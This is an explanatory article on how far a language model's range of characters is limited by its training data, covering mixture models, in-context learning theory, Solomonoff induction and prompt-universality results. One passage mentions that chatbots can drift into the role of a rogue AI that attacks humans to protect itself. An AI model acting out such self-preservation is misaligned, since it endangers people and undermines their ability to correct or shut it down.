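# How far a language model's range of characters is limited by its training data

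## What it means for a model's characters to be bounded

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given the start of a document, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the tokens that actually came next receive high probabilities. The training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews, news articles, forum threads and program code. Many people wrote it, in different moods and for different reasons, and a network that predicts their text well can also generate new text in the manner of particular writers.

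A *persona* is a stable set of traits, beliefs, goals and style that a model represents and uses to produce the text of one speaker or author. Researchers disagree about how large a model's range of personas is and how much the training text determines it. Some describe the range as infinite, while others tie it to the people, fictional characters and machines in the training text. The answer matters to social scientists who survey a model in place of people, because its range must include those people. It also matters to companies that want an unusual character for a chatbot, because they need to know whether the model can take on one that nobody has written. Calling the range *bounded* means that the training text limits it, but there are several kinds of limit, and they are easy to confuse.

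### From predicting words to representing speakers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the opening of a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop together in a vacuum chamber. When the opening described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. Andreas then changed the opening to say that Pat had never seen the demonstration before. This time the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and then explained that Pat was wrong.

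The right next words here depend on facts about Pat as well as facts about gravity. The correction at the end comes from a narrator who knows more physics than Pat does. People with beliefs wrote the training text, so a predictor will make fewer errors if it keeps track of who is speaking and what that person thinks, even though beliefs are not an explicit part of the training procedure.

On this basis, Andreas claims that models sometimes form "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and of the people mentioned in it, and that these representations then steer what the model writes next. Andreas is right to hedge, because the same GPT-3 model also produced a narrator who contradicts themselves, saying that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that their mother always made it for them in childhood.

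A toy experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions from a single author. A third of the authors believed the propositions in a set A, a third believed those in a set B, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on the documents without author labels. Of the documents that the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average over A-type documents, the network generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

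So the network had learned a set of authors from text that never named them, and it could be made to write as one of them on demand. The network as a whole did not represent its small world consistently. The exact number of authors in the training text is also known, which is not true for a model trained on much of the internet.

### The mixture picture

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into one equation:

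p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here c is the context (the text so far), u is the next utterance, and z is the speaker, including the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, which the text does not label. p(z|c) is the probability of each speaker given the context, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that this speaker would say u next. The integral adds up the product of the two over all speakers, which gives the probability of the utterance.

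Suppose a tax inspector arrives at a shopkeeper's door in a story, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the inspector being dour and 0.1 to the inspector being cheerful. A dour inspector would open with "What a lovely shop!" 0.1% of the time, and a cheerful one 5% of the time. The probability of the remark is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. The remark is evidence about the speaker, so once it appears, the probability that the inspector is cheerful rises from 10% to about 85% (0.005 divided by 0.0059). This is *conditioning*, in which text narrows the model's *persona distribution*, the probabilities it gives to different personas, without changing its weights.

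A model need not settle on one character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. The chatbot keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the player asks it to generate the final reveal again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. In their account, many characters are likewise compatible with the conversation at any moment, and each new line rules some out.

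A short description rules out few characters. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit many people, so two runs from the same description may produce speakers who contradict each other in everything the description left out. They do not count this as an error, but they use a long narrative backstory to narrow the range to something close to an individual.

One can write any probability distribution over text as a mixture in infinitely many ways, so the equation is a claim about language models only if something inside the model corresponds to z. Andreas's classifier provides evidence of this for a toy network. Kang and colleagues state the equation for human dialogue and extend it to models by arguing that training pulls a model towards the distribution of its corpus, though the two match exactly only with ideal data and complete training. The equation also doesn't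 specify which speakers the integral runs over, and the dispute about the size of the range is over which speakers to include.

### Base models, post-training and the Assistant

A *base model* is a model trained only to predict text. The GPT-3 version in the Pat example was not quite a base model, since OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, but the skill does not depend on that training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. In the model's completion, David writes her a lukewarm reference.

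Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by writing the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a character called *the Assistant*, and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. This character is distinct from the network that writes its lines. A prompt with some sample conversations is enough for a rudimentary chatbot. *Post-training* then adjusts the network's weights, through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, to make the Assistant's lines more helpful, accurate and harmless.

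*The persona selection model* formally describes pretraining as teaching a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each post-training example is then evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response and reduces the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation can shift further. The paper also allows the model to learn during post-training that the Assistant has skills no persona in the pretraining text had, such as knowing Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools.

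Kang and colleagues give a bleaker account of the same process, in which the personality part of z hardly depends on c after instruction tuning, so the model writes in one voice whatever the context. If they are right, we can infer little about the base model's range of characters from the finished chatbot. An observation by Marks and colleagues suggests that much of the base model's behaviour survives outside the chat format. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue layout, it did not write a poem but continued the text as if it were a field in a programmer's notebook file. They leave open whether post-training also adds some agency that doesn't belong to any persona.

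### Who claims that a model can become anything

Shanahan and colleagues credit a writer known as janus with the idea of a language model as a *simulator* and its characters as *simulacra*. On this view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. It produces characters that appear to have them, much as the same physical laws produce both foxes and rabbits without favouring either.

Shanahan and colleagues describe such a simulator as "capable of role-playing an infinity of characters". That range can still have limits, because an infinite set can leave out a great deal, as the set of even numbers leaves out every odd number. They also write that the roles a chatbot drifts into depend largely on "the panoply of characters that feature in the training set". A chatbot can slide into the role of the rejected lover, or of the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself, because both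 are familiar from stories.

*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) makes a stronger claim: "All possible simulacra already exist in the simulator (LLM)". The paper cites Shanahan and colleagues for its framework but goes beyond them here. It then adds that the model cannot display all of these simulacra natively, so it needs prompting. It also refers to simulacra that the model took in during pretraining, so "all possible" may mean only those that the data supplied. The claim is there to motivate a prompting method, which the paper tests on two dialogue tasks, and neither task measures how many characters a model has.

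Other writers tie characters more closely to the training data. Andreas claims only that a model can represent "properties of an agent likely to have produced that context". In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) focuses on the Assistant, a character that began with little detail and that models had to fill in, partly from what people write about language models. Marks and colleagues describe personas as "based on entities appearing in training data", including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, places the changes that post-training makes "roughly within the space of existing personas".

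These wordings suggest three rival answers. The most restrictive is *replay*, in which the model can only reproduce characters that appear in its training text. This view is hard to defend in its strict form. Andreas imagines a model partway through a sentence giving the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few if any authors in the training data believe they are, but a plausible continuation has to fit the other things that such an author would think. He calls a language model a "smoothed version" of the distribution of human text, and smoothing gives some probability to authors who resemble the real ones but are not any of them.

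According to the *recombination* answer, the model combines traits from different sources into characters that the data never contained, with no practical limit on their number. Fifty traits that can each be present or absent allow about a quadrillion combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. But each trait still has to come from the text. In Andreas's encyclopedia, for example, recombination can't produce an author who believes a proposition found in neither A nor B.

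*Universality* is the most permissive of the three answers and the only one that means a model can become anything. On this view, the model approximates a space of all characters, including kinds that nobody has written. This requires *extrapolation*, producing a trait, or a degree of a trait, outside the range in the data.

Anthropic's wording seems to fit recombination best. A space includes the points between its examples, and "roughly" allows for some characters slightly outside it. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding new stories to the training text in which AI systems are comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, because they consider such traits rare in fiction. Adding these stories would be of little use if the model could already produce every character equally easily.

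Deciding between recombination and universality requires a character with a trait that the training data lacks. It is very hard to be sure that a web-sized corpus lacks a trait, so an impressive new character from a large model is usually consistent with both.

### Five questions about a tax inspector

Take a cheerful tax inspector from Tarvenia, a country invented for the purpose. Whether a model can "be" her is really five questions.

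A character such as the inspector is *possible* if the model can output her text at all. Her text must be in the *support* of the model's distribution, which is the set of outputs with more than zero probability. Standard language models give every token a nonzero probability, so they could in principle produce any finite text, including hers. So could a network with random weights that had never been trained on any text. A model can become any character in this sense, so this sense is of little use for describing a model's limits.

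She is *reachable* if a realistic prompt can produce her. In terms of the equation, this means that some context c that a person might plausibly write makes p(z|c) large for speakers like her. A prompt that dictated her every sentence would not count. She is probably easy to reach, since cheerfulness, tax inspectors and invented countries are all common in text and a single line of description can combine them. A speaker whose dominant emotion no one has ever described is a harder case, because it is not obvious what to write in the prompt.

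She is *probable* if the model often produces her without being asked. A character that is easy to elicit on request may still almost never appear without one. If most inspectors in the training text are dour, a story that merely mentions an inspector will seldom include her, and a chatbot asked about tax will answer as the Assistant. Shanahan and colleagues likewise write that only a tiny subset of simulacra has a probability much above zero at any given time.

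She is *faithful* if she behaves as such a person would, which concerns the term p(u|c,z). If she tells a farmer on page two that barns are exempt, one test is whether she still thinks so on page forty. Others are whether her good cheer survives the offer of a bribe, and whether it affects her decisions or only her tone. One could check a simulated voter's answers against those of real voters, but no Tarvenian inspectors exist, so one can only check whether she is consistent with her description and with herself. The model's own abilities also limit how faithful she can be. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps because the author wanted the character to be wrong, or perhaps because the author did not know any better. Likewise, an inspector who is supposed to be brilliant at sums will still make whatever mistakes the model cannot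 avoid.

Finally, she is *trainable* if further training can install her, for example by fine-tuning on a thousand pages of her casework. Training changes the weights, and therefore every probability in the equation, so it could produce characters that no prompt can. According to the persona selection model, training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response, so training on her delight in tax returns may instead produce a character who is delighted by everything.

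Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. A proof that every text has positive probability does not show that anyone can find a prompt that produces a given character. When prompted characters all sound alike, the cause may be poor faithfulness rather than a narrow range. A character that never appears by default may appear when the prompt includes one sentence asking for it.

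### Simulated mind or fictional character

Philosophers disagree about what a persona is. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three views. Realism holds that a model that takes on a persona has the persona's mental states. Simulationism holds that the model simulates the persona. Fictionalism holds that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism, arguing that realism cannot explain how training would produce the mental states and that simulationism, taken literally, raises hard conceptual questions.

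This objection may not apply to one version of realism. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions, but locates them in the conversation, which a user and one or more models sustain together. It relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist idea, roughly that a thing has beliefs if describing it in terms of beliefs is what makes its behaviour predictable. It takes no position on whether the characters are conscious.

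Fictionalism has also met objections. In 2023, Mallory proposed an earlier form that treats conversation with a chatbot as a game of make-believe the user plays. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that this overlooks the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator. The objection is weaker against a fictionalism that locates the characters in the model's output, because a calculator's output contains no fictional characters.

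We can study the range without settling any of this. The five questions are about which texts a model produces, in which contexts, with what probability, and after what training. A realist and a fictionalist can run the same experiment and record the same result, just as two critics can agree on the list of characters in *Hamlet* while disagreeing about whether Hamlet exists in any sense.

The dispute affects how to count individual characters. If a character belongs to a conversation, the same cheerful inspector in two conversations counts as two characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes instead that personas correspond to stable regions among a model's internal activations, so both conversations could draw on a single persona. But a model's range consists of the kinds of character it can produce, and the cheerful inspector is one kind on either view.

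## What formal results show about the set of reachable characters

Every character is possible, in the first of the five senses, because of the softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores s for the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An exponential is never zero, however low the score. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, though, so it can be tiny: an untrained network that rates 100,000 tokens about equally gives any particular speech of 1,000 tokens a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Training can raise or lower that number but can't bring it to zero. (Chatbot software often discards the least likely tokens before picking one, and this does remove some texts, but the limit then comes from the software and not from the model.)

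Short prompts limit which outputs a model can reach, most obviously when the software always picks the most likely token, because the prompt then fixes the entire reply. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that prompts of n tokens can then produce at most Vⁿ different outputs, where V is the size of the vocabulary. When they gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. There are vastly more texts of a thousand tokens than prompts of ten, so short prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Which texts they reach depends on how a prompt acts on the model's mixture of speakers.

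### A prompt as evidence about the speaker

The equation for a mixture of speakers has an older relative in work on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that each training document has a hidden concept behind it, drawn from a prior distribution, and that the concept governs which words follow which. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. For a model that fits the training distribution exactly, this leads to the equation that Kang and colleagues use, with the concept in place of the speaker. Bayes' rule supplies the weight of each speaker given the prompt. For one persona set against everything else in the mixture, it comes to

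odds after n sentences = prior odds × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

where each R is the number of times more likely this persona is to write the sentence than the rest of the mixture is.

Suppose that one speaker in a million in a model's mixture is a lighthouse keeper, and that she is four times as likely as any other speaker to produce each sentence of the prompt. After five sentences, her probability is still only about 0.1%. After ten, her odds have grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, and her probability is about 51%. After fifteen, it is 99.9%. A short prompt can therefore reach a rare character, provided its text distinguishes that character from the others. But if her prior weight is zero, her probability stays at zero however long the prompt is.

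The constant factor of 4 is a simplification. In a real prompt, a second remark about the moon is weaker evidence than the first, because the first has already shifted the rest of the mixture towards other people with odd views about the moon.

The keeper can have zero weight in the mixture even though the softmax result gives her every speech a positive probability, because a model can produce a character's words by accident. Suppose that no persona in the mixture resembles her, and that each would write any given sentence of hers with a probability of 10⁻¹². Ten of her sentences then have a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. The first sentence doesn't make the second more likely, because every persona was equally unlikely to write it. Now suppose that the mixture does contain her, with a weight of one in a million, and that she would write each sentence with a probability of one in a thousand. The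 ten sentences then have a probability of at least 10⁻³⁶, and her earlier sentences make her later ones more likely because they are evidence that she is the persona writing.

A mixture's probability for the next sentence is a weighted average of the probabilities its personas give that sentence, so a prompt cannot raise the mixture's probability above the highest one given by any persona. If no persona fits the prompt well, the weight still concentrates on the one that fits best.

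Xie and colleagues prove a result of this kind for hidden Markov models, a simple family of text generators. In their result, the weight of each wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks roughly as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples in the prompt and r is a negative number that measures how much worse the wrong concept explains them. Prompts usually differ from ordinary documents (a list of names and nationalities doesn't read like a biography), which adds an error to each example. The proof holds if the examples' information about the concept outweighs this error. It also assumes that the right concept is in the pretraining family and that the prior covers the whole family, so it doesn't show that a prompt can reach a concept the model doesn't already have.

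The paper also reports experiments without that assumption. Small networks were trained on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, generated from a mixture of five concepts. With 64 examples of ten tokens each in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) predicted the right token about 60% of the time, and a 16-layer one about 85%. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new random concepts. It also failed for a network trained on random transitions, whose training data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no coherent documents.

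However, a network trained on only five concepts gains little from learning how concepts vary in general, and one trained on text by millions of authors may do better with a new author. Trained networks also only approximate Bayesian updating. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that the gap between their predictions and the exact Bayesian ones generally shrinks with more training and longer contexts. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large models' predictions violate a condition every Bayesian predictor must satisfy.

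### The distribution that minimises the training loss

Where do the prior weights come from? Training minimises the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x from the corpus. If p̂ is the distribution of texts in the corpus, then

average loss = −Σ p̂(x) log q(x) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂ ‖ q)

The first term, the entropy of the corpus, doesn't depend on the model. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the corpus, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

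Suppose a corpus contains ten greetings by tax inspectors, nine dour and one cheerful. A model that gives dour greetings a probability of 0.9 and cheerful ones 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325, while a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. If the first model assigns 5% to ecstatic greetings, which the corpus lacks, and scales the other two probabilities down proportionally, its loss rises to 0.376. Training penalises any probability assigned to characters absent from the corpus, so the optimum, rather than covering all conceivable speakers, is the distribution of the corpus. As Kang and colleagues note, this matches the distribution of real people only if the corpus is representative of them.

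Taken literally for whole documents, this would imply that a language model can only replay its corpus, because the best possible model of a finite corpus gives all of its probability to the documents in it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) adds the conditions that the network must be able to represent the corpus distribution and that training must be able to find that solution. Neither condition holds for a large language model. A network with ten billion weights and a corpus of ten trillion tokens has a thousand tokens for every weight, so it cannot store them all and has to rely on regularities that many documents share. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

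The network therefore has some probability left over for texts outside the corpus, and which texts receive it depends on the architecture and training procedure, not the loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. A simple way to summarise many inspectors is to learn what inspectors do and what cheerfulness sounds like, which would give some probability to a cheerful inspector even if the corpus had none. The loss thus keeps a model's characters close to its corpus, and any new character arises because the model has not reached the optimum.

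Every describable character may well have some positive probability of appearing in human writing, because a patient enough person could follow the rules of any program by hand and publish the result. But the training corpus is only a sample of that writing. A corpus of ten billion documents will usually contain no example of a character who appears in one document in a trillion, so training cannot distinguish that character's probability from zero.

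### What a universal space of characters would be

There is a mathematical object that does cover every character in a precise sense. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence that a computer program could generate. It uses a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. If one feeds U a program whose bits come from coin flips, the probability that its output begins with the text x is

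M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Every program contributes, and short ones contribute most. M is the *Solomonoff prior*, and predicting with it amounts to Bayesian updating over all programs.

Solomonoff's method of prediction, with a character treated as a program that produces her speech, gives a positive weight to every character that a computer could simulate. Each additional bit in a character's shortest program halves her weight. Twenty additional bits reduce it by a factor of about a million, and ten sentences that each favour her by a factor of 4 (two bits) make up for this. If a program of N bits generates a text, the method makes fewer than N errors on it and then predicts it perfectly. For programs that include some randomness, the total squared error over an infinite text is at most K ln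 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source.

We can now state what it would mean for a language model q to cover a universal space of characters. For every character μ that some program could simulate, there would have to be a fixed weight w > 0 such that

q(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

for texts x of every length. The weight may be tiny, but it must not shrink as the text grows. This condition is much stronger than positive probability. In the accidental case above, each additional sentence made the keeper's text a trillion times less likely under the model, while she herself would have found it perfectly natural, so no fixed w could exist.

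No actual language model can meet the condition. For any model, we can define a character who always says the token to which the model gives the lowest probability. A program can simulate this character by running the model and choosing that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the model gives each of the character's tokens a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, so the text becomes less likely with every token and the model never learns to predict it. Solomonoff's prior escapes this argument only because no program can compute it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a more general conclusion by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation to Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties.

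The contrarian is barely a character, so it would be unfair to reject universality because of it. A weaker claim could still be interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version of the prior by limiting the programs to L bits, the running time to s steps and the output to n symbols. A model might approximate this version for large limits, but it would have to learn the right weights, most obviously from training data generated by random programs.

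### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data by running random programs on BrainPhoque, a small universal machine they built with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and wrote up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They then trained five types of network, each in three sizes, to predict the next symbol, using 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences per step. They also proved that, with unlimited data, an ideal learner trained this way would converge to the corresponding version of Solomonoff's prior.

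The true Solomonoff predictor isn't available for comparison, so they calculated a loose bound on its performance from shortened forms of the programs that had produced the sequences. All the networks beat this bound, and larger ones generally did better. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as expected from the theory.

In a separate experiment, they trained networks on a narrower family of random sources for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor almost exactly, so for this family the network had learned to average over all the possible sources. The transformers trained on program data also transferred some of what they had learned to 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but the gain in accuracy was small. Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. They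 say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

They also remark that one could see the in-context learning of large language models as "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". This is probably the best formal argument that a language model can become anything. But it depends on how many kinds of pattern a model can pick up from a prompt, and a model could pick up a great many while giving almost no weight to most kinds of speaker.

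The convergence proof depends on where the data comes from. The researchers show that they can make some programs more likely than others without losing universality, as long as every possible opening of a program keeps a positive probability. This let them sample "interesting" programs 137 times as often. Web text is not guaranteed to meet this condition, because it consists of books, code and conversations that people wrote for their own purposes, and it covers a small and uneven selection of people, purposes and programs. The researchers count this as an advantage of ordinary training data, since people want models to do human tasks and a random program is extremely unlikely to produce anything resembling Shakespeare. But it also keeps the optimum of training on web text away from the universal prior. A network trained only on BrainPhoque output would be closer to universal than any chatbot,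 but it would have no recognisable characters.

### Counting combinations of traits

Recombination does not require a universal prior. Suppose that 30 traits describe a character, each at one of five levels. There are then 5³⁰ possible profiles, or about 9 × 10²⁰. Even if every token in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens came from a different character with a different profile, the corpus would contain only about one in nine million of the possible profiles. A profile picked at random would almost certainly be missing from it.

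Whether the model can produce the missing profiles depends on the form of its prior over speakers, which could differ even if the corpus were the same. The prior could be a weighted list of authors, which gives zero weight to any profile that no author had. Or it could weight each profile by multiplying together the frequencies of its trait levels, which gives every profile a positive weight, including the billions of billions that the corpus lacks. If all levels are equally common, each profile has a weight of 5⁻³⁰, and about 35 sentences that each favour it by a factor of 4 will bring it to even odds.

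This makes the three rival answers more precise. Under replay, the prior covers only the speakers in the corpus. Under recombination, it covers all combinations of the traits and levels in the corpus, but gives zero weight to a sixth level or a thirty-first trait. Under universality, it covers every speaker that a program could simulate. Xie and colleagues suggest something like recombination for concepts that their networks failed to learn. A model might split a concept into content and form, learn general operations such as copying and reordering, and apply them to content that never appeared with them in training.

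The number of possible profiles shows that most of them are absent from the training data. This is true whatever the model does with them, so it is not evidence that the model has a prior of the second type. A model might accept a description that lists 30 traits but let only four of them affect what it writes. With five possible values per trait, it would then have 5⁴, or 625, distinguishable characters, however many descriptions users typed in. The number of possible prompts isn't evidence either. LLaMA's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² five-token prompts, enough to give each profile its own, but a model may still play all the characters the same way.

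The figure of 9 × 10²⁰ also assumes that the traits are independent, but many trait words overlap in meaning, such as "talkative", "outgoing" and "sociable". If the 30 traits all followed from six underlying ones with five levels each, there would be only 15,625 distinct profiles. A large corpus could easily contain each of them many times, and recombining traits would then produce no profile that a model couldn't reach by replaying characters from the corpus. The number of dimensions a real model uses has to be measured, since it can't be derived from this arithmetic.

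However, traits can go together for two reasons, and only one of them reduces the number of distinct characters. Talkative and chatty go together because they are nearly the same trait. Dourness and tax inspection go together because writers seldom make inspectors cheerful, but a cheerful inspector is still a distinct character. A model could produce one if it had learned cheerfulness and tax inspection separately, but not if it had learned only that inspectors are dour.

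### Prompts as programs

Another group of results appears to support universality directly. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that the right prompt can make some transformers with fixed weights compute almost any function from inputs to outputs. If a character is a function that maps what someone says to a reply, one such network could produce the replies of almost any character.

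One formal result uses *prefixes*, prompts made of numerical vectors rather than words, which are inserted ahead of the input at every layer of the network. The construction relies on attention, the operation by which a transformer averages information from other positions, with more weight on those that best match the current one. Each vector in the prefix stores a possible input and the target function's output for it. Given a new input, attention finds the nearest stored inputs and averages their outputs. With enough vectors, this can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A single attention head (one unit of this mechanism) is enough for functions of one input, and a network with T + 2 attention layers can handle sequences of length T.

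The prefix is in effect a table of answers, and the network only looks up responses in it. Whoever writes the table must already know how the character would respond to everything. Such a prompt dictates the character's every sentence, and the definition of a reachable character rightly excluded prompts of this kind.

The tables are also enormous. Petrov and colleagues give a bound on the required length that grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the input, which must be at least 8. For m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 10¹¹⁴. If a network is instead trained for the task, the number of weights it needs typically grows as (1/ε)ᵐ, so halving the error multiplies that number by 256. Petrov and colleagues stress that their bound may be far from tight, and *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*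 (2025) lowers a bound of this type considerably by changing one of the network's components. Petrov and colleagues also show how to replace each vector with a string of ordinary tokens, which makes the prompt even longer.

The biggest limitation of these results is that they rely on specially chosen weights. Petrov and colleagues construct their network by hand and acknowledge that training on real data is unlikely to produce one like it. An earlier proof in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also needs a specially built transformer, and the paper identifies limits for transformers that are less favorably built. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes further in one respect by proving that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt for that function. This transformer acts as Solomonoff's machine U, with the prompt as the program.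 But a proof that such a transformer exists does not show that GPT-3, or any other trained model, is one.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They prove that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones, again with the right vectors in front of the input. One computes these vectors from examples of the function's inputs and outputs, so all the information about the function comes from the prompt. This result weakens the case for universality of characters. Because even an untrained network is universal in this sense, the property cannot be what people mean when they say that a model has learned to become anyone, and it does not help predict which characters a given corpus makes available.

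The results are more restrictive for a network whose weights come from ordinary training. In their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix cannot change the relative attention an attention layer gives to the tokens of the input. The prefix can only draw some attention to itself, which reduces the rest in proportion, and push the layer's output in particular directions. The restriction is less strict in deeper networks, where the prefix can affect the attention of later layers, but Petrov and colleagues give evidence that prefixes are still less powerful than changes to the weights.

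They then tested this on small networks. A one-layer transformer that had learned to sort digits in ascending order got 0% of sequences right when they tried to use a prefix to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all its weights raised this to 85%. A second network learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it did one at random, but a prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could also produce a task that was not in the training data, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. For a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, the best prefix achieved 1%.

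These tasks are very different from personalities, but the results fit what recombination predicts. The prefix selected skills the network already had and combined two of them, but it could not add a new one. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion with a Bayesian analysis that treats finding the best prompt as finding the best evidence to condition on. They argue that no prompt can reach some targets, which require changing the weights instead. Petrov and colleagues add that changing only as many weights as there are numbers in the prefix can be enough to learn the new task. Training may therefore produce a character that no prompt can reach, even if it changes few weights.

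## Small models whose training data is fully known

A language model might memorize the particular speakers in its training data or learn what speakers are like in general. It is hard to tell which happened in a model trained on the web, because nobody knows everything the web contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks on data they generate themselves. In most of these experiments, the data consists of numbers, and a *task* (a rule that connects inputs to outputs) takes the place of a speaker.

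### A list of tasks or the whole space

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

A prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs from one task, but not w. The network has to predict each output from the pairs before it, so it must infer the task, much as a reader infers who is speaking from what the speaker has said so far.

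Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random from a bell curve, and they trained the network only on those. Every training sequence had fresh inputs and noise, so the network could memorise tasks but not sequences. The main runs used 128 million sequences, or two million per task when M is 64 and about 3,900 when M is 32,768. The researchers then tested the network on new tasks from the same bell curve.

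They compared its predictions with those of two ideal estimators. One, which they call dMMSE and which we can call the *list estimator*, is Bayesian, with the M training tasks as its prior. It estimates w as a weighted average of those tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here j runs over the pairs seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25. A task that fits the pairs badly loses its weight. No estimator can do better on the training tasks, so a network that fully minimised its training loss would behave like this one. The other estimator is *ridge regression*:

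ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. It is also Bayesian, but its prior is the bell curve itself, which covers every possible w. No estimator can do better on new tasks.

To see the difference, suppose each task is one number, w, instead of eight, and the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1. A prompt comes from a new task, w = 2, and its first pair is x = 1 and y = 2. The list estimator puts almost all its weight on w = 1, which fits the pair less badly than w = −1, and its estimate never exceeds 1 however many pairs follow. Ridge regression estimates 2/1.25 = 1.6 after this pair and 8/4.25 = 1.88 after four such pairs, and its estimate keeps approaching 2 as more are added.

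With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the network behaved like the list estimator. It did as well as possible on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the list estimator.

The researchers then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, this encouraged the network to memorise them. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the effect reversed. Above that threshold, more sequences made the network behave more like ridge regression, even though memorising the tasks would have given it a lower training loss.

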